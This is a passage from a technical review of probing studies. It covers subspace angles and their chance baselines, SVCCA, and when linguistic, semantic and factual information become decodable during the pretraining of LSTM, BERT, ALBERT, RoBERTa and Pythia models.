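Whether directions are weighted equally can matter a lot, as Yamagiwa and colleagues found for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, each head reads and writes through subspaces with 64 of the model's 768 dimensions. The researchers compared a measure based on principal angles, which weights directions equally, with an older score that gives more weight to the dominant ones. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. The angle-based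 measure also picked out more of the heads that earlier work had found to cooperate on a particular task. This result favours equal weighting for heads, whose 64 dimensions are all part of the model, but it may not carry over to probes, because a probe's weakest directions could be just a by-product of fitting it.

### From several angles to one number

The algorithm produces a list of angles. The standard routine in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns them from largest to smallest without summarising them. The formula in *Subspace Chronicles* also gives a list, but the paper's plots show one value for each comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues, who used the same measure on Pythia models, describe it as returning an angle between 0° and 90°.

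The single value is most likely the mean of the subspace angles. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, uses mean subspace angles. It cites *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020), which also averaged the angles.

Both papers compared languages within one multilingual model, and their results suggest that the mean angle is related to how well probes and parsers transfer between languages. Chi and colleagues trained a structural probe for each of 11 languages. They ranked the languages by how close their subspaces were and by how well a probe trained on one language worked on another. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 on one accuracy measure and 0.82 on the other. In the 2022 paper, the angles between dependency-relation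 probes correlated at 0.73 with how well a full parser transferred from one language to another. The probe's own parsing scores correlated with the parser's transfer at 0.97, so the angle misses much of what matters for transfer.

Averaging also discards information. In the worked example the mean is 26.6°, which is not the angle between any pair of principal directions. A mean of 45° between two planes could come from angles of 0° and 90°, where one direction is unchanged and the other is completely new, or from angles of 45° and 45°, where the whole plane has turned. A claim that a subspace "shifted by 45°" during training could therefore describe either change, and only the full list of angles can distinguish them.

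### The unused direction in a softmax probe

A probe with C classes has C columns, but only C − 1 directions affect its predictions. This is because the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a vector v to every column of the probe has this effect, since it adds the dot product of v and the hidden state to every score.

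The verb-and-noun probe from the earlier example has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so it gives the hidden state (2, 1, 5) scores of 2 and 1. Adding (0, 0, 7) to both columns changes these scores to 37 and 36, but the probabilities stay the same for this and every other hidden state. The original and modified probes therefore make identical predictions, yet their columns span different planes, with principal angles of 0° and 84° and a mean of 42°.

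The two probes have the same difference between their columns, (1, −1, 0). C columns have C − 1 independent differences, so Wang and colleagues subtract the average column from every column and keep the C − 1 leading directions of the result. For a probe that predicts a number, such as how common a word is, they keep its single direction.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues define the subspace by all C columns. With their sparsity-inducing prior, a shared shift as large as the 7 in the example is unlikely to remain after training, but orthonormalising scales even a small remaining shift to unit length. For 51 part-of-speech tags this hardly matters, because one spurious direction can raise the mean angle by at most 90°/51, or about 1.8°. For a two-class task, such as sentiment or coreference, it can raise the mean angle by up to 45°. The angles for those tasks are therefore less trustworthy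 unless the researcher first subtracts the average column from every column.

### The angle to expect by chance

Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The expected overlap between random subspaces grows with their dimensions and is easy to calculate.

Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles equals the sum of the squared entries of M. This total works as a count of shared dimensions. If two subspaces are each spanned by a few axes from the same set, it equals the number of axes they share.

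Let the larger subspace have q dimensions, and choose the coordinate axes so that the first q of them span it. Now draw a random vector of length 1. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each averages 1/d. The vector's projection onto the larger subspace has a squared length equal to the sum of the first q squared coordinates, which averages q/d. The smaller subspace has p basis vectors, and each contributes q/d on average, so the expected total is pq/d. Dividing by the p angles gives

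mean squared cosine = q/d

The smaller dimension, p, cancels out, so the root-mean-square cosine between unrelated subspaces is the square root of q/d. Its arccosine gives a typical angle between them.

The next table applies this formula to BERT's 768 dimensions. The results are calculations, not published measurements. Two of the sizes, 17 and 67, come from *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), the recurrent-network study that found nearly flat probe curves.

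| Dimensions of the larger subspace (q) | Example | Mean squared cosine | Root-mean-square cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | positive and negative sentiment | 0.003 | 0.05 | 87° |
| 17 | coarse part-of-speech tags | 0.022 | 0.15 | 81° |
| 51 | fine part-of-speech tags | 0.066 | 0.26 | 75° |
| 67 | fine semantic tags | 0.087 | 0.30 | 73° |

(The table counts one dimension per class. Dropping the unused direction changes the last three angles by less than a degree, and for sentiment it raises the angle from 87° to about 88°.)

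An angle of 80° indicates some overlap between two sentiment subspaces, but less overlap than chance between two semantic-tag subspaces. When the subspaces differ in size, the larger one determines the angle expected by chance. That angle is 75° between sentiment and part of speech, and 86° between sentiment and inference, which has three classes. Sentiment could therefore look closer to part of speech than to inference just because part of speech has more labels.

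The chance level also depends on the width of the model. For a subspace of 51 dimensions, it is 72° in a Pythia model with hidden states of 512 numbers and 84° in one with 5,120. The structural probes that Chi and colleagues used could have up to 128 dimensions, and at that size the chance level is 66°. This doesn't affect their ranking of languages, provided the probes all have the same size.

Other work already uses baselines of this kind. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the overlaps between attention heads with a reference distribution from random subspaces. By the formula above, two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small should, on average, share about 5.3 of their 64 dimensions (64 × 64/768). Wang and colleagues measure how much of the training-loss gradient falls inside a probe's subspace, then divide this by rank/d, the average share captured by a random subspace of the same rank.

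The formula can also help check how *Subspace Chronicles* reduced its angles to one number. For two random 51-dimensional subspaces, the mean angle is about 77°, slightly above the 75° that corresponds to the root-mean-square cosine. *Subspace Chronicles* reports angles consistently above 80° between models with different seeds. If the reported value is the mean, part-of-speech subspaces from different seeds overlap even less than random ones. This is possible because the sparsity-inducing prior may leave each probe relying on a different set of coordinates. The value could also be another summary, such as the largest angle, but that would be close to 90° for unrelated subspaces of this size. The earlier papers make the mean more likely, though the gap from 77° leaves some doubt.

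The prior could also shift the chance level in the other direction. If two probes used the same 300 of the 768 coordinates, unrelated 51-dimensional subspaces would typically be 66° apart instead of 75°, because they share a smaller space. Hidden states can have a similar effect if most of their variation lies in a few directions. A better baseline for real probes would be the measured angles between probes trained on random labels for the same hidden states, with the same number of classes.

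Small angles also need a baseline. Two probes trained on the same task and checkpoint, but from different random weights, will probably not learn exactly the same matrix. The angle between them is the smallest shift the method can detect. If that angle were 10°, an angle of 12° between two checkpoints would be hardly any evidence that the model had changed.

### Why different seeds have no shared coordinates

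All these angles are meaningful only if the two probes use the same coordinate system, so that the fifth number in one hidden state plays the same role as the fifth number in the other. Models trained from different seeds don't share a coordinate system.

Shuffling the 768 coordinates of a trained BERT model's hidden states, and rearranging the rows and columns of all its weight matrices to match, doesn't change the model's output for any text. The shuffled model encodes the same information about nouns, organised in the same way, but in different coordinates. Its probe is therefore the original probe with the rows shuffled. The angles between the subspaces defined by the two probes would probably be close to chance, even though the models are equivalent.

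Pretraining doesn't favour one ordering of the coordinates over another. The random initial weights determine which coordinates end up carrying which information, so this differs between seeds. Large angles between seeds would therefore appear even if all the models had learned the same structure. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the large angles they found as evidence that initial conditions affect representations more than small differences in the training data do. That holds for which coordinates carry the information, but the angles can't show that the models organise grammar differently.

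Checkpoints from one run are easier to compare. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so a coordinate's role mostly carries over from one step to the next. Different tasks probed at one checkpoint are easier still, because they use the same hidden states. (The learned layer weights are a complication here, since two probes may draw on different layers.)

The coordinate system can drift even within a run. Suppose the whole hidden space rotates by 30° between two checkpoints, including the subspaces for nouns, topics and everything else. The noun probe's directions change, but their position relative to the other subspaces does not. The principal angles between the noun probes at the two checkpoints can't show whether the whole space rotated or only the noun subspace changed.

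### SVCCA

Researchers can compare models that don't share coordinates by comparing the values those coordinates take on the same text. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), a paper on learning dynamics, introduced the best-known method for this, singular vector canonical correlation analysis.

The method starts by running both networks on the same N inputs, for example the tokens of a test corpus. Each unit in a layer, meaning one coordinate of its hidden state, produces one value per input, so a unit becomes a list of N numbers. The method then compares the two layers in two steps:

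1. Apply singular value decomposition to each layer's table of values and keep the directions with the most variance, enough to cover 99% of the total. The remaining directions are mostly noise.
2. Find a weighted sum of the first layer's remaining directions and a weighted sum of the second layer's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Then find the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This is canonical correlation analysis.

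The usual score is the average of these correlations.

Suppose two models each have two units, and we record each unit's output on the same four tokens. In the first model, the units produce x = (1, −1, 1, −1) and y = (1, 1, −1, −1). In the second, they produce x + y = (2, 0, 0, −2) and x − y = (0, −2, 2, 0). If we compare the units one pair at a time, no correlation is stronger than 0.71, so the models look only partly alike. But x is half the sum of the second model's units, and y is half their difference. Canonical correlation analysis finds these combinations and returns two correlations of 1.

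Raghu and colleagues show the same effect in two small networks they trained on one task from different initial weights. The most active units behaved quite differently in each network. After SVCCA aligned the two networks, the leading pairs of directions were almost identical, apart from some reversed signs.

SVCCA and principal angles are closely related. Statisticians call the cosines of principal angles canonical correlations, according to the documentation for MathWorks' *subspacea*, a routine that computes these angles. The two methods differ in the space where the subspaces lie. A probe's columns are vectors with one entry per coordinate of the hidden state, so shuffling the coordinates moves them. In SVCCA, each unit is a vector with one entry per token. Shuffling or mixing the units doesn't move the space they span, for the same reason that rescaling a probe doesn't change its angles.

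Only the second step has this tolerance. The first step keeps the directions with the most variance, and stretching some units changes which directions those are. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in image networks, where a layer that only rescales its inputs had a score slightly below 1 when compared with the layer before it.

SVCCA correlates values token by token, so both networks have to process the same inputs. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose angles instead because the tokens of their mailing-list posts can't be paired with those of their film reviews. With angles, they can compare any two probe matrices from the same model, even if they trained the probes on different text.

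Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to study linguistic categories without a probe. They trained a separate network to predict the next word's tag, ran it and the language model on the same text of about 191,000 tokens, and compared their layers. Once the tagger is trained, the comparison requires no labels, so it works on text from any source. But it measures how closely an entire layer of the language model resembles a layer of the tagger, and doesn't identify a part-of-speech subspace within the language model.

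SVCCA scores also need baselines. In theory they run from 0 to 1, but when Saphra and Lopez compared their language model with the same model trained from another random seed, the score never rose much above 0.64, which they treated as a practical ceiling. For a floor, they compared the language model with taggers trained on shuffled labels, which still resembled it to some extent.

The amount of text sets another floor, which follows from the formula for random subspaces. Here the space has N dimensions, one per token, so two unrelated layers with 500 directions each have an expected mean squared correlation of 500/N. With 191,000 tokens, the root-mean-square correlation is about 0.05. With 1,000 tokens it is 0.71, and two layers with nothing in common would look strongly related. (This calculation treats the tokens as independent, and neighbouring words in real text are not, so the true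 floor is probably somewhat higher.)

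## The order in which syntax, semantics and knowledge become decodable

Saphra and Lopez compared their language model with taggers to find out which linguistic categories it learns first. They found that it learns part of speech early and topic late. Over the next few years, three other groups asked a similar question about transformers, using probes and far more checkpoints. The groups agree that most grammatical information becomes decodable early in pretraining, but disagree about whether syntax comes before semantics.

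### Part of speech and topic in a recurrent network

The language model in the SVCCA study was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary. It had two recurrent layers and learned to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. Saphra and Lopez trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, which held over 227 million tokens. After each epoch, they ran the model on their test text and compared its layers with those of five taggers.

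The five taggers were smaller LSTMs, each trained to predict a label for the next word. Two predicted parts of speech, one using 17 coarse tags and the other 36 fine ones. Another two predicted semantic tags, one coarse and one fine. The fifth predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from, as a proxy for its topic.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. It was least similar to the topic tagger, and that similarity took the longest to stabilise. The model was more similar to a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels than to the real topic tagger. Saphra and Lopez suggest that early in training the network discards the context needed to recognise a topic, and that it later gets better at retaining content words over long distances.

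The comparison between part of speech and topic is fair because both taggers were trained on the same Wikipedia articles. The comparison with semantic tags is weaker. Throughout training, the semantic taggers were less similar to the language model than the coarse part-of-speech tagger was, which the researchers attribute to the longer-range context that semantic tags require. However, the part-of-speech tagger was trained on text from the language model's training set and the semantic taggers on a different corpus, and the researchers acknowledge that shared text may raise similarity. When they used taggers that label the current word instead of the next one, the coarse part-of-speech tagger no longer scored consistently higher. Lower similarity throughout training also shows only that the model resembled the semantic taggers less, not that it learned semantic tags later.

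An earlier workshop paper by Saphra and Lopez (2018), *Language Models Learn POS First*, gives more detail on timing. Similarity to the part-of-speech tagger peaked before the first cut in the learning rate, then dipped slightly and levelled off, while similarity to the topic tagger kept rising. Since the dip followed the cut, the training schedule may have contributed to it.

### Why the probe curves stayed flat

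Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probing, training small non-linear classifiers on the LSTM's hidden states at different epochs. The classifiers' scores hardly changed across epochs, even though the model's predictions kept improving and its hidden states kept changing. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying training, and suspected that the probes might be memorising each word's usual tag.

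Another possible explanation is that the measurements started too late. This is an inference from the experimental set-up, and the paper does not test it. Each update used 1,400 tokens (40 sequences of 35), and the first epoch took about 162,000 updates, or about 227 million tokens. In BERT, the steep phase was over after 133 million tokens, of which only about 19 million were prediction targets. The LSTM predicts every token, so it had learned from about 12 times as many targets before the first probe. If it also had a steep phase, that phase was probably over by then.

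Two of their other results fit this explanation. SVCCA, which the researchers consider the more sensitive method, also showed part-of-speech information from the first measurements. The curves also stayed flat for probes that predicted the *next* word's tag, a task where memorising each word's own tag is less useful, although a probe could still learn that a noun often follows "the".

Memorisation by the probes probably played a part too. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues found that non-linear probes scored much higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa, and sometimes almost as high as they did at any point in training. Such a probe would produce a flat curve no matter when the measurements began.

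The curve should be flat from step 0 if memorisation is responsible, but should rise within the first 162,000 updates if the measurements started too late. A researcher could settle this by retraining the LSTM and saving checkpoints during the first epoch. Either way, probe curves for transformers do rise when the probes are linear and the checkpoints start early, so the conclusion that probes can't follow training was too pessimistic.

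### Function words before content words

Linguists divide parts of speech into closed and open classes. Closed classes, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, have few members and rarely gain new ones. Open classes, such as nouns, verbs and names, have thousands of members. Three of the studies, each using a different measure, found that closed classes settle first.

In the workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez looked at gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how each training example changes the network. They measured how concentrated the gradient for a word is, using

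c(x) = ‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁

The concentration is the length of the gradient x divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1, so the concentration is 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the length is still 1 but the sum is 2, so the concentration is 0.5. A high value means the word mainly changes a few pathways in the network.

Frequent closed-class words had highly concentrated gradients early in training, and the concentration soon stabilised. The gradients of frequent open-class words kept becoming more concentrated. The researchers propose that closed-class words shape the network first because they give clear signals about syntax. An open-class word such as "report" can be a noun or a verb, so it is a poorer guide to sentence structure but gives more information about the topic.

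Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, tested whether a model could produce the words themselves. They trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights. It has only 12 million parameters, which made it practical to store about 1,000 checkpoints from a run of a million steps. They gave it two tests on the same annotated sentences:

- In token reconstruction, the model receives the full sentence and has to recover each word from its own output vector. They ran this test every 1,000 steps.
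- In mask prediction, the model has to fill in a hidden word from its context. They ran this one every 5,000 steps.

ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. Its mask prediction improved in a similar order, but more slowly. BERT also learned function words first.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that both frequency and part of speech affect how soon ALBERT learns a word. They grouped words by frequency rank to test whether the high frequency of function words could explain the whole pattern. ALBERT learned the words ranked 50 to 99 faster than rarer ones, but they found no clear difference between the words ranked 300 to 349 and those ranked 1,550 to 1,599. The order in which it learned verb forms did match their average frequency, with the third-person singular ("walks") first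 and the present participle ("walking") last.

Some of the early success on function words may also come from guessing common words. A model that has learned only that "the" is the most common word will fill in many hidden determiners correctly. Such guessing explains the reconstruction results less easily, because a model that answers "the" everywhere can't recover the different prepositions.

### From grammar to facts

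Chiang and colleagues also trained linear probes on ALBERT for four tasks. They classed part of speech and constituents (such as noun phrases) as syntactic, and coreference and semantic role labelling as semantic. Semantic role labelling means identifying who did what to whom, for example that the dog does the chasing in "The dog chased the cat".

All four curves had a similar shape. Scores on the syntactic probes rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then fluctuated without improving further, and the semantic scores rose alongside them. The score for semantic roles peaked around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. These results come from layer 8, and the curves differed somewhat between layers, so the decline may mean only that the information became harder to read from that layer. BERT and ELECTRA, a third model that learns to detect replaced words, showed the same general pattern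 of a fast rise followed by a plateau or slight decline.

ALBERT's recall of facts changed less predictably during pretraining. It correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after …" at 200,000 steps, but not at 100,000, 500,000 or a million. Other facts, such as the manufacturer of the Nokia Lumia 800, stayed correct from 100,000 steps onwards. World knowledge grew overall, but for some types of fact the final model did worse than earlier checkpoints. The researchers infer that the model's knowledge depends on the text it has processed recently and that it loses some of what it learned earlier.

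Liu and colleagues more systematically compared linguistic information with facts, commonsense and reasoning. They tested about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa with five existing sets of tests. Only one set requires training a classifier, while the others use the model's own predictions.

| What the test covers | How it works | Share of training needed for 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic labels | linear probe on hidden states | 20% |
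| Grammaticality | the model should prefer "broke the unicycle" to "broken the unicycle" | 36% |
| Facts, and some commonsense | the model fills in a missing word | mostly over 50% |
| Commonsense | the model should prefer the sensible sentence | mostly over 50% |
| Reasoning | the model chooses between a few words | mostly not learned |

Grammar came before facts even when measured with grammaticality tests, which use no classifier. The gap therefore can't be explained entirely by the training that probes get from annotated sentences, though that might help them reach a high score sooner than fact tests. The fact tests are also stricter, because the right word has to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. That can't explain the whole gap either, since one set of commonsense tests compares whole sentences, as the grammaticality tests do, and scores on it also rose slowly.

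Scores on two of the fact and commonsense tests improved slowly and steadily, while scores on others fluctuated or even fell. On reasoning, RoBERTa never did better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects. Its score on a test of antonyms and negation rose quickly, fell, and rose again near the end of training.

These findings partly conflict with those from ALBERT. Liu and colleagues report that factual knowledge does improve during training, and they attribute the difference to the choice of tests. The facts used to test ALBERT all came from one dataset, and RoBERTa's score on that dataset also levelled off quickly.

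The first 20% of RoBERTa's run is 200,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. That is nearly as much text as BERT processes in all 2 million steps of a MultiBERTs run. The result therefore shows that linguistic information comes early relative to facts, but not that it requires little text.

To test whether the order depends on the corpus, Liu and colleagues trained five more models. Three used about 12 GB of text each, from Wikipedia, news or stories. All three learned linguistic information before the other kinds. The choice of text affected factual knowledge the most and linguistic probe results relatively little. The model trained on stories learned facts very slowly and had the worst commonsense scores. The model trained on Wikipedia learned facts faster than the one trained on news, possibly because many of the fact tests were drawn from Wikipedia.

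The other comparison varied the amount of text. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 GB to 12 GB made little difference to any kind of knowledge. A 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories led to faster learning and better final scores. The researchers suggest that diversity may matter more than quantity. But the mixture was both larger and more diverse than the other corpora, and the study had no single-source 36 GB corpus to separate the two effects.

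### The steep phase in BERT

The RoBERTa and ALBERT studies show the order of learning over hundreds of thousands of steps. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues looked at the first few thousand steps. Their 2,610 probes covered nine tasks in 290 models, one for each combination of checkpoint and seed.

The F1 scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and slowly after that. The steep phase is only 0.5% of the full run. The scores differed little between seeds, so the timing doesn't depend on one particular set of initial weights. The tasks differed mainly in how their scores changed after the steep phase.

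| Task | When F1 levels off |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | around step 10,000 |
| Topic | around step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | around step 10,000, with more variation |
| Dependency relations | around step 100,000 |
| Coreference | around step 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment and inference | early growth, then a small further rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | some improvement after step 100,000, but mostly near chance |

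"Levels off" here means that the score passes 90% of its final value. Tasks with a high score at step 0, including part of speech and coreference, need less improvement to reach that threshold. Coreference still took until about step 100,000, so its late convergence is more convincing than the early convergence of part of speech.

The researchers also checked whether the steep phase was specific to the text they used for probing. They took probes trained on news and magazines and tested them on conversations and web text, and they tested probes for dependencies and sentiment on tweets. The scores were generally lower, but they rose in the same period.

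Codelength kept falling after F1 had stopped rising, which shows that the relevant information was still becoming easier to extract. This was true for part of speech, and also for coreference, inference and question answering, where F1 improved little at any stage. A researcher who looked only at F1 might conclude that BERT had learned very little about the last three tasks.

### What improves later

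Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plotted F1 separately for groups of labels in three tasks, because a task's average score can hide large differences between its labels.

Most part-of-speech classes changed little after step 10,000, but nouns continued to improve. Among named-entity classes, times and numbers levelled off early. People and organisations improved most in later training, and events and products also gained. The researchers attribute this to the difference between closed and open classes. A model soon encounters nearly all the determiners and number words of English, but it keeps coming across new names.

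This agrees with the order in which ALBERT learned to reproduce words. The ALBERT tests don't use a probe, so the early lead of closed-class words can't be due only to probes memorising them. Frequency remains a partial explanation for both results.

Among dependency relations, functional ones, such as the link between a determiner and its noun, levelled off early. Clausal relations, which connect a verb to a clause that depends on it, converged only towards step 100,000. In "She said that the man who called was angry", the clausal relation links "said" to "angry", the head of the dependent clause, seven words later. Relations between modifiers and the words they modify also improved more strongly from step 100,000 onwards.

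Sentiment, inference and question answering improved at about the same time. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest there may be a second learning phase in which the model combines the syntactic information it already has with more distant context. The timing is suggestive, but they describe their whole study as correlational. They did not, for example, prevent a model from learning clausal relations to test whether it then did worse on sentiment.

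### Fine-tuning from early checkpoints

Fine-tuning, unlike probing, continues to train all of the model's weights on a labelled task. If a checkpoint contains more useful linguistic information than an earlier one, it should perform better after fine-tuning. This checks the probe curves without depending on what a linear classifier can decode.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. For most tasks, the largest gains came between steps 1,000 and 20,000, in line with the probes. Most tasks reached 90–95% of their final result when fine-tuning started from step 20,000, but not when it started from step 5,000, in the middle of the steep phase. Dependency relations continued to improve until the end of pretraining, and question answering became usable only after step 20,000.

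Part of speech was an exception because fine-tuning reached the final score even from random weights. The labelled sentences were enough to teach the task, so fine-tuning can't confirm when BERT acquires part-of-speech information during pretraining.

The other two transformer studies also found that most of the benefit comes early. When Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the checkpoint at 250,000 steps averaged 80.23. Pretraining continued for another 750,000 steps, but no later checkpoint averaged more than 81.50. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa reached 97% of its best result on grammatical acceptability after 16% of pretraining, and on sentiment after 32%. Two benchmarks designed to require common sense took longest.

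Encoders for some languages with less text could therefore already be useful for tasks such as tagging. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that at least 60 languages in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, have as much text as BERT processes in its first 10,000 steps. However, the 10,000-step estimate comes from English, and languages with more word forms may need more text.

### Does syntax come before semantics?

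The four studies seem to give different answers. Saphra and Lopez found that part of speech is learned before topic, while Chiang and colleagues concluded that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop simultaneously. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' summary, BERT acquires syntax rapidly, and semantic and reasoning tasks benefit from later improvements. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured and how early in pretraining it began measuring.

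| Study | First checkpoint after training begins | Tasks on the semantic side | Main finding about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Lopez | about 162,000 updates | semantic tags, topic | part of speech before topic |
| Chiang and colleagues | step 1,000 for word reconstruction | coreference, semantic roles | syntax and semantics together |
| Liu and colleagues | within the first 12,800 steps | not separated from syntax | linguistic information before facts and commonsense |
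| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | step 10 | semantic tags, topic, sentiment, inference and others | most tasks rise together but level off at different times |

The ALBERT and BERT results are compatible where their tasks overlap. Coreference, one of the two semantic tasks in the ALBERT study, improves together with the syntactic tasks there. In BERT, it follows nearly the same course as dependency relations, which are syntactic. Much of the later semantic improvement in BERT comes from the sentiment and inference tasks, which have no equivalent in the ALBERT study.

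The order also depends on whether we compare when learning starts or when it ends. In BERT, scores for part of speech, dependencies, coreference and semantic tags all rise most between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so syntax and semantics emerge together if we judge by when the steep rise starts. The scores level off at different times, but the order doesn't match the division between syntax and semantics. Scores for semantic tags and topic level off around step 10,000, and those for dependency relations around step 100,000.

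Two other properties predict the order better. One is how much context a label requires. A determiner is recognisable almost on its own, while a clausal relation can depend on words that are far apart. The other is how many different words the model has to learn about, which would explain why names and nouns improve for so long. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) summarises the SVCCA result as an expansion from short-range to long-range properties. *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (Saphra, 2021) similarly concludes that LSTMs learn short sequences first and build longer ones from them.

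The best evidence for both properties comes from comparisons within a task. Functional and clausal relations are both syntactic, and the same probe predicts them from the same sentences, yet they converge at different times. Numbers and people's names also share a task but converge at different times. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable because the datasets, the number of labels and the scores at step 0 all differ.

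The order in which two kinds of information emerge also doesn't show that one depends on the other. Learning syntax might help a model learn semantics, but Saphra and Lopez point out that it could instead hinder it. Networks learn frequent and unambiguous features quickly, and this can slow the learning of rarer ones, an effect called gradient starvation. Learning part of speech might therefore delay semantic features. To distinguish the two possibilities, Saphra and Lopez propose training models in which particular aspects of linguistic structure have been decorrelated from the rest of the representation. Semantic learning should then get worse if syntax helps it and speed up if syntax competes with it.

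Topic doesn't fit the explanation based on context. It is a property of a whole document, and the LSTM captured it last, but in BERT it levels off as early as part of speech does. The LSTM's late first checkpoint can't explain the difference, because by the end of its first epoch the LSTM had processed more text than BERT needed for topic to level off, and its similarity to the topic tagger was still rising.

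One reason may be that the two topic tasks differ in difficulty. In BERT, the probe had to choose between 20 mailing lists, and a single word such as "goalkeeper" can be enough to identify one. The LSTM's tagger had to distinguish 100 Wikipedia articles and got only 36% of its labels right. The measures also differ. A probe can read topic from a few directions even if the layer as a whole barely resembles a topic tagger. Finally, BERT can use later words, which the LSTM can't. Of the four models, only the LSTM was trained to predict the next token, so the late rise of topic could come from its training objective rather than its recurrent design.

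## Whether the order holds for next-token, larger and multilingual models

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied one size of masked model, trained on English, and noted that larger next-token models still needed testing. Other researchers have since studied Pythia and OLMo models of up to 12 billion parameters over the course of training. Most used different tasks or measures, so only some of their results are directly comparable with those for BERT.

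### The same probes on fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues, including Müller-Eberstein, came closest to repeating the BERT study. They trained the same kind of probe on the PolyPythias models for seven tasks: coreference, dependency relations, named entities, part of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens of English text. Because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

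In models of every size, F1 begins to improve around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. It climbs quickly until about step 10,000, or 20 billion tokens, then levels off for most tasks. The codelength ratio falls over the same period. The researchers describe one rise shared by all seven tasks and don't give separate timings for each. On this coarse scale, syntax and semantics emerge together, as they did in BERT.

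(The paper's labels for the phases can mislead. It places a "critical" learning phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the discussion under that heading puts most of the learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The probe results support the earlier dates.)

Next-token prediction alone is unlikely to explain why Saphra and Lopez's LSTM captured topic so late. Pythia models also predict the next token, and van der Wal and colleagues don't report that topic lags behind part of speech in them.

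The researchers also remark that the learning phases in Pythia occur at the same time as those in BERT. The timing matches in steps but not in tokens, because Pythia's batches are much larger. By the end of the steep phase, around step 10,000, a Pythia model has processed many times as much text as BERT has at that step. Early learning may therefore depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. But the two suites differ in batch size, objective and learning-rate schedule, so the match in steps could be a coincidence.

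### How much sizes and seeds differ

Van der Wal and colleagues joined each model's scores for all tasks and checkpoints into one series, then correlated these series between model sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio. These correlations are limited evidence that models of different sizes learn each task at the same time. In every size, scores start low and end high, and some tasks are harder than others, so the series would correlate strongly even if scores on one task rose a few thousand steps later in the small models.

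Size had a clearer effect on the final scores. For semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, models with more than 100 million parameters ended with codelength ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models, which means this information was easier to extract from them. One possible reason is that these tasks involve many different words, which a small model has less room to store. The final ratios for part of speech, dependencies and coreference were similar across all sizes.

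The smallest models also lost some of their earlier gains. Their probe scores didn't stay level after step 10,000, and their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410 million parameters. The researchers link the drop in accuracy to saturation, which earlier work traced to a mismatch between a small model's narrow hidden states and its output matrix.

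Probe scores varied little between seeds, but the models' answers varied more. For each model size, the researchers measured how often two seeds chose the same answer on a benchmark, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. The researchers suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because at that point all the models choose the same wrong answers.

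In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), training loss spiked and final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The researchers identified these outliers from accuracy, loss and the weights, not from probes. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as the average size and the variance, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs pass through the states in order, but the two outliers enter the third state too early, skip the fourth and later fall back to an earlier state.

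The weights of the outlier runs began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped. But the researchers could predict a run's final accuracy from its sequence of states only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation. Two of the ten runs were outliers, which is also a reason for caution about studies of the larger Pythia models, because nobody can check whether a single run is typical.

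### Sentiment before syntax in OLMo 2

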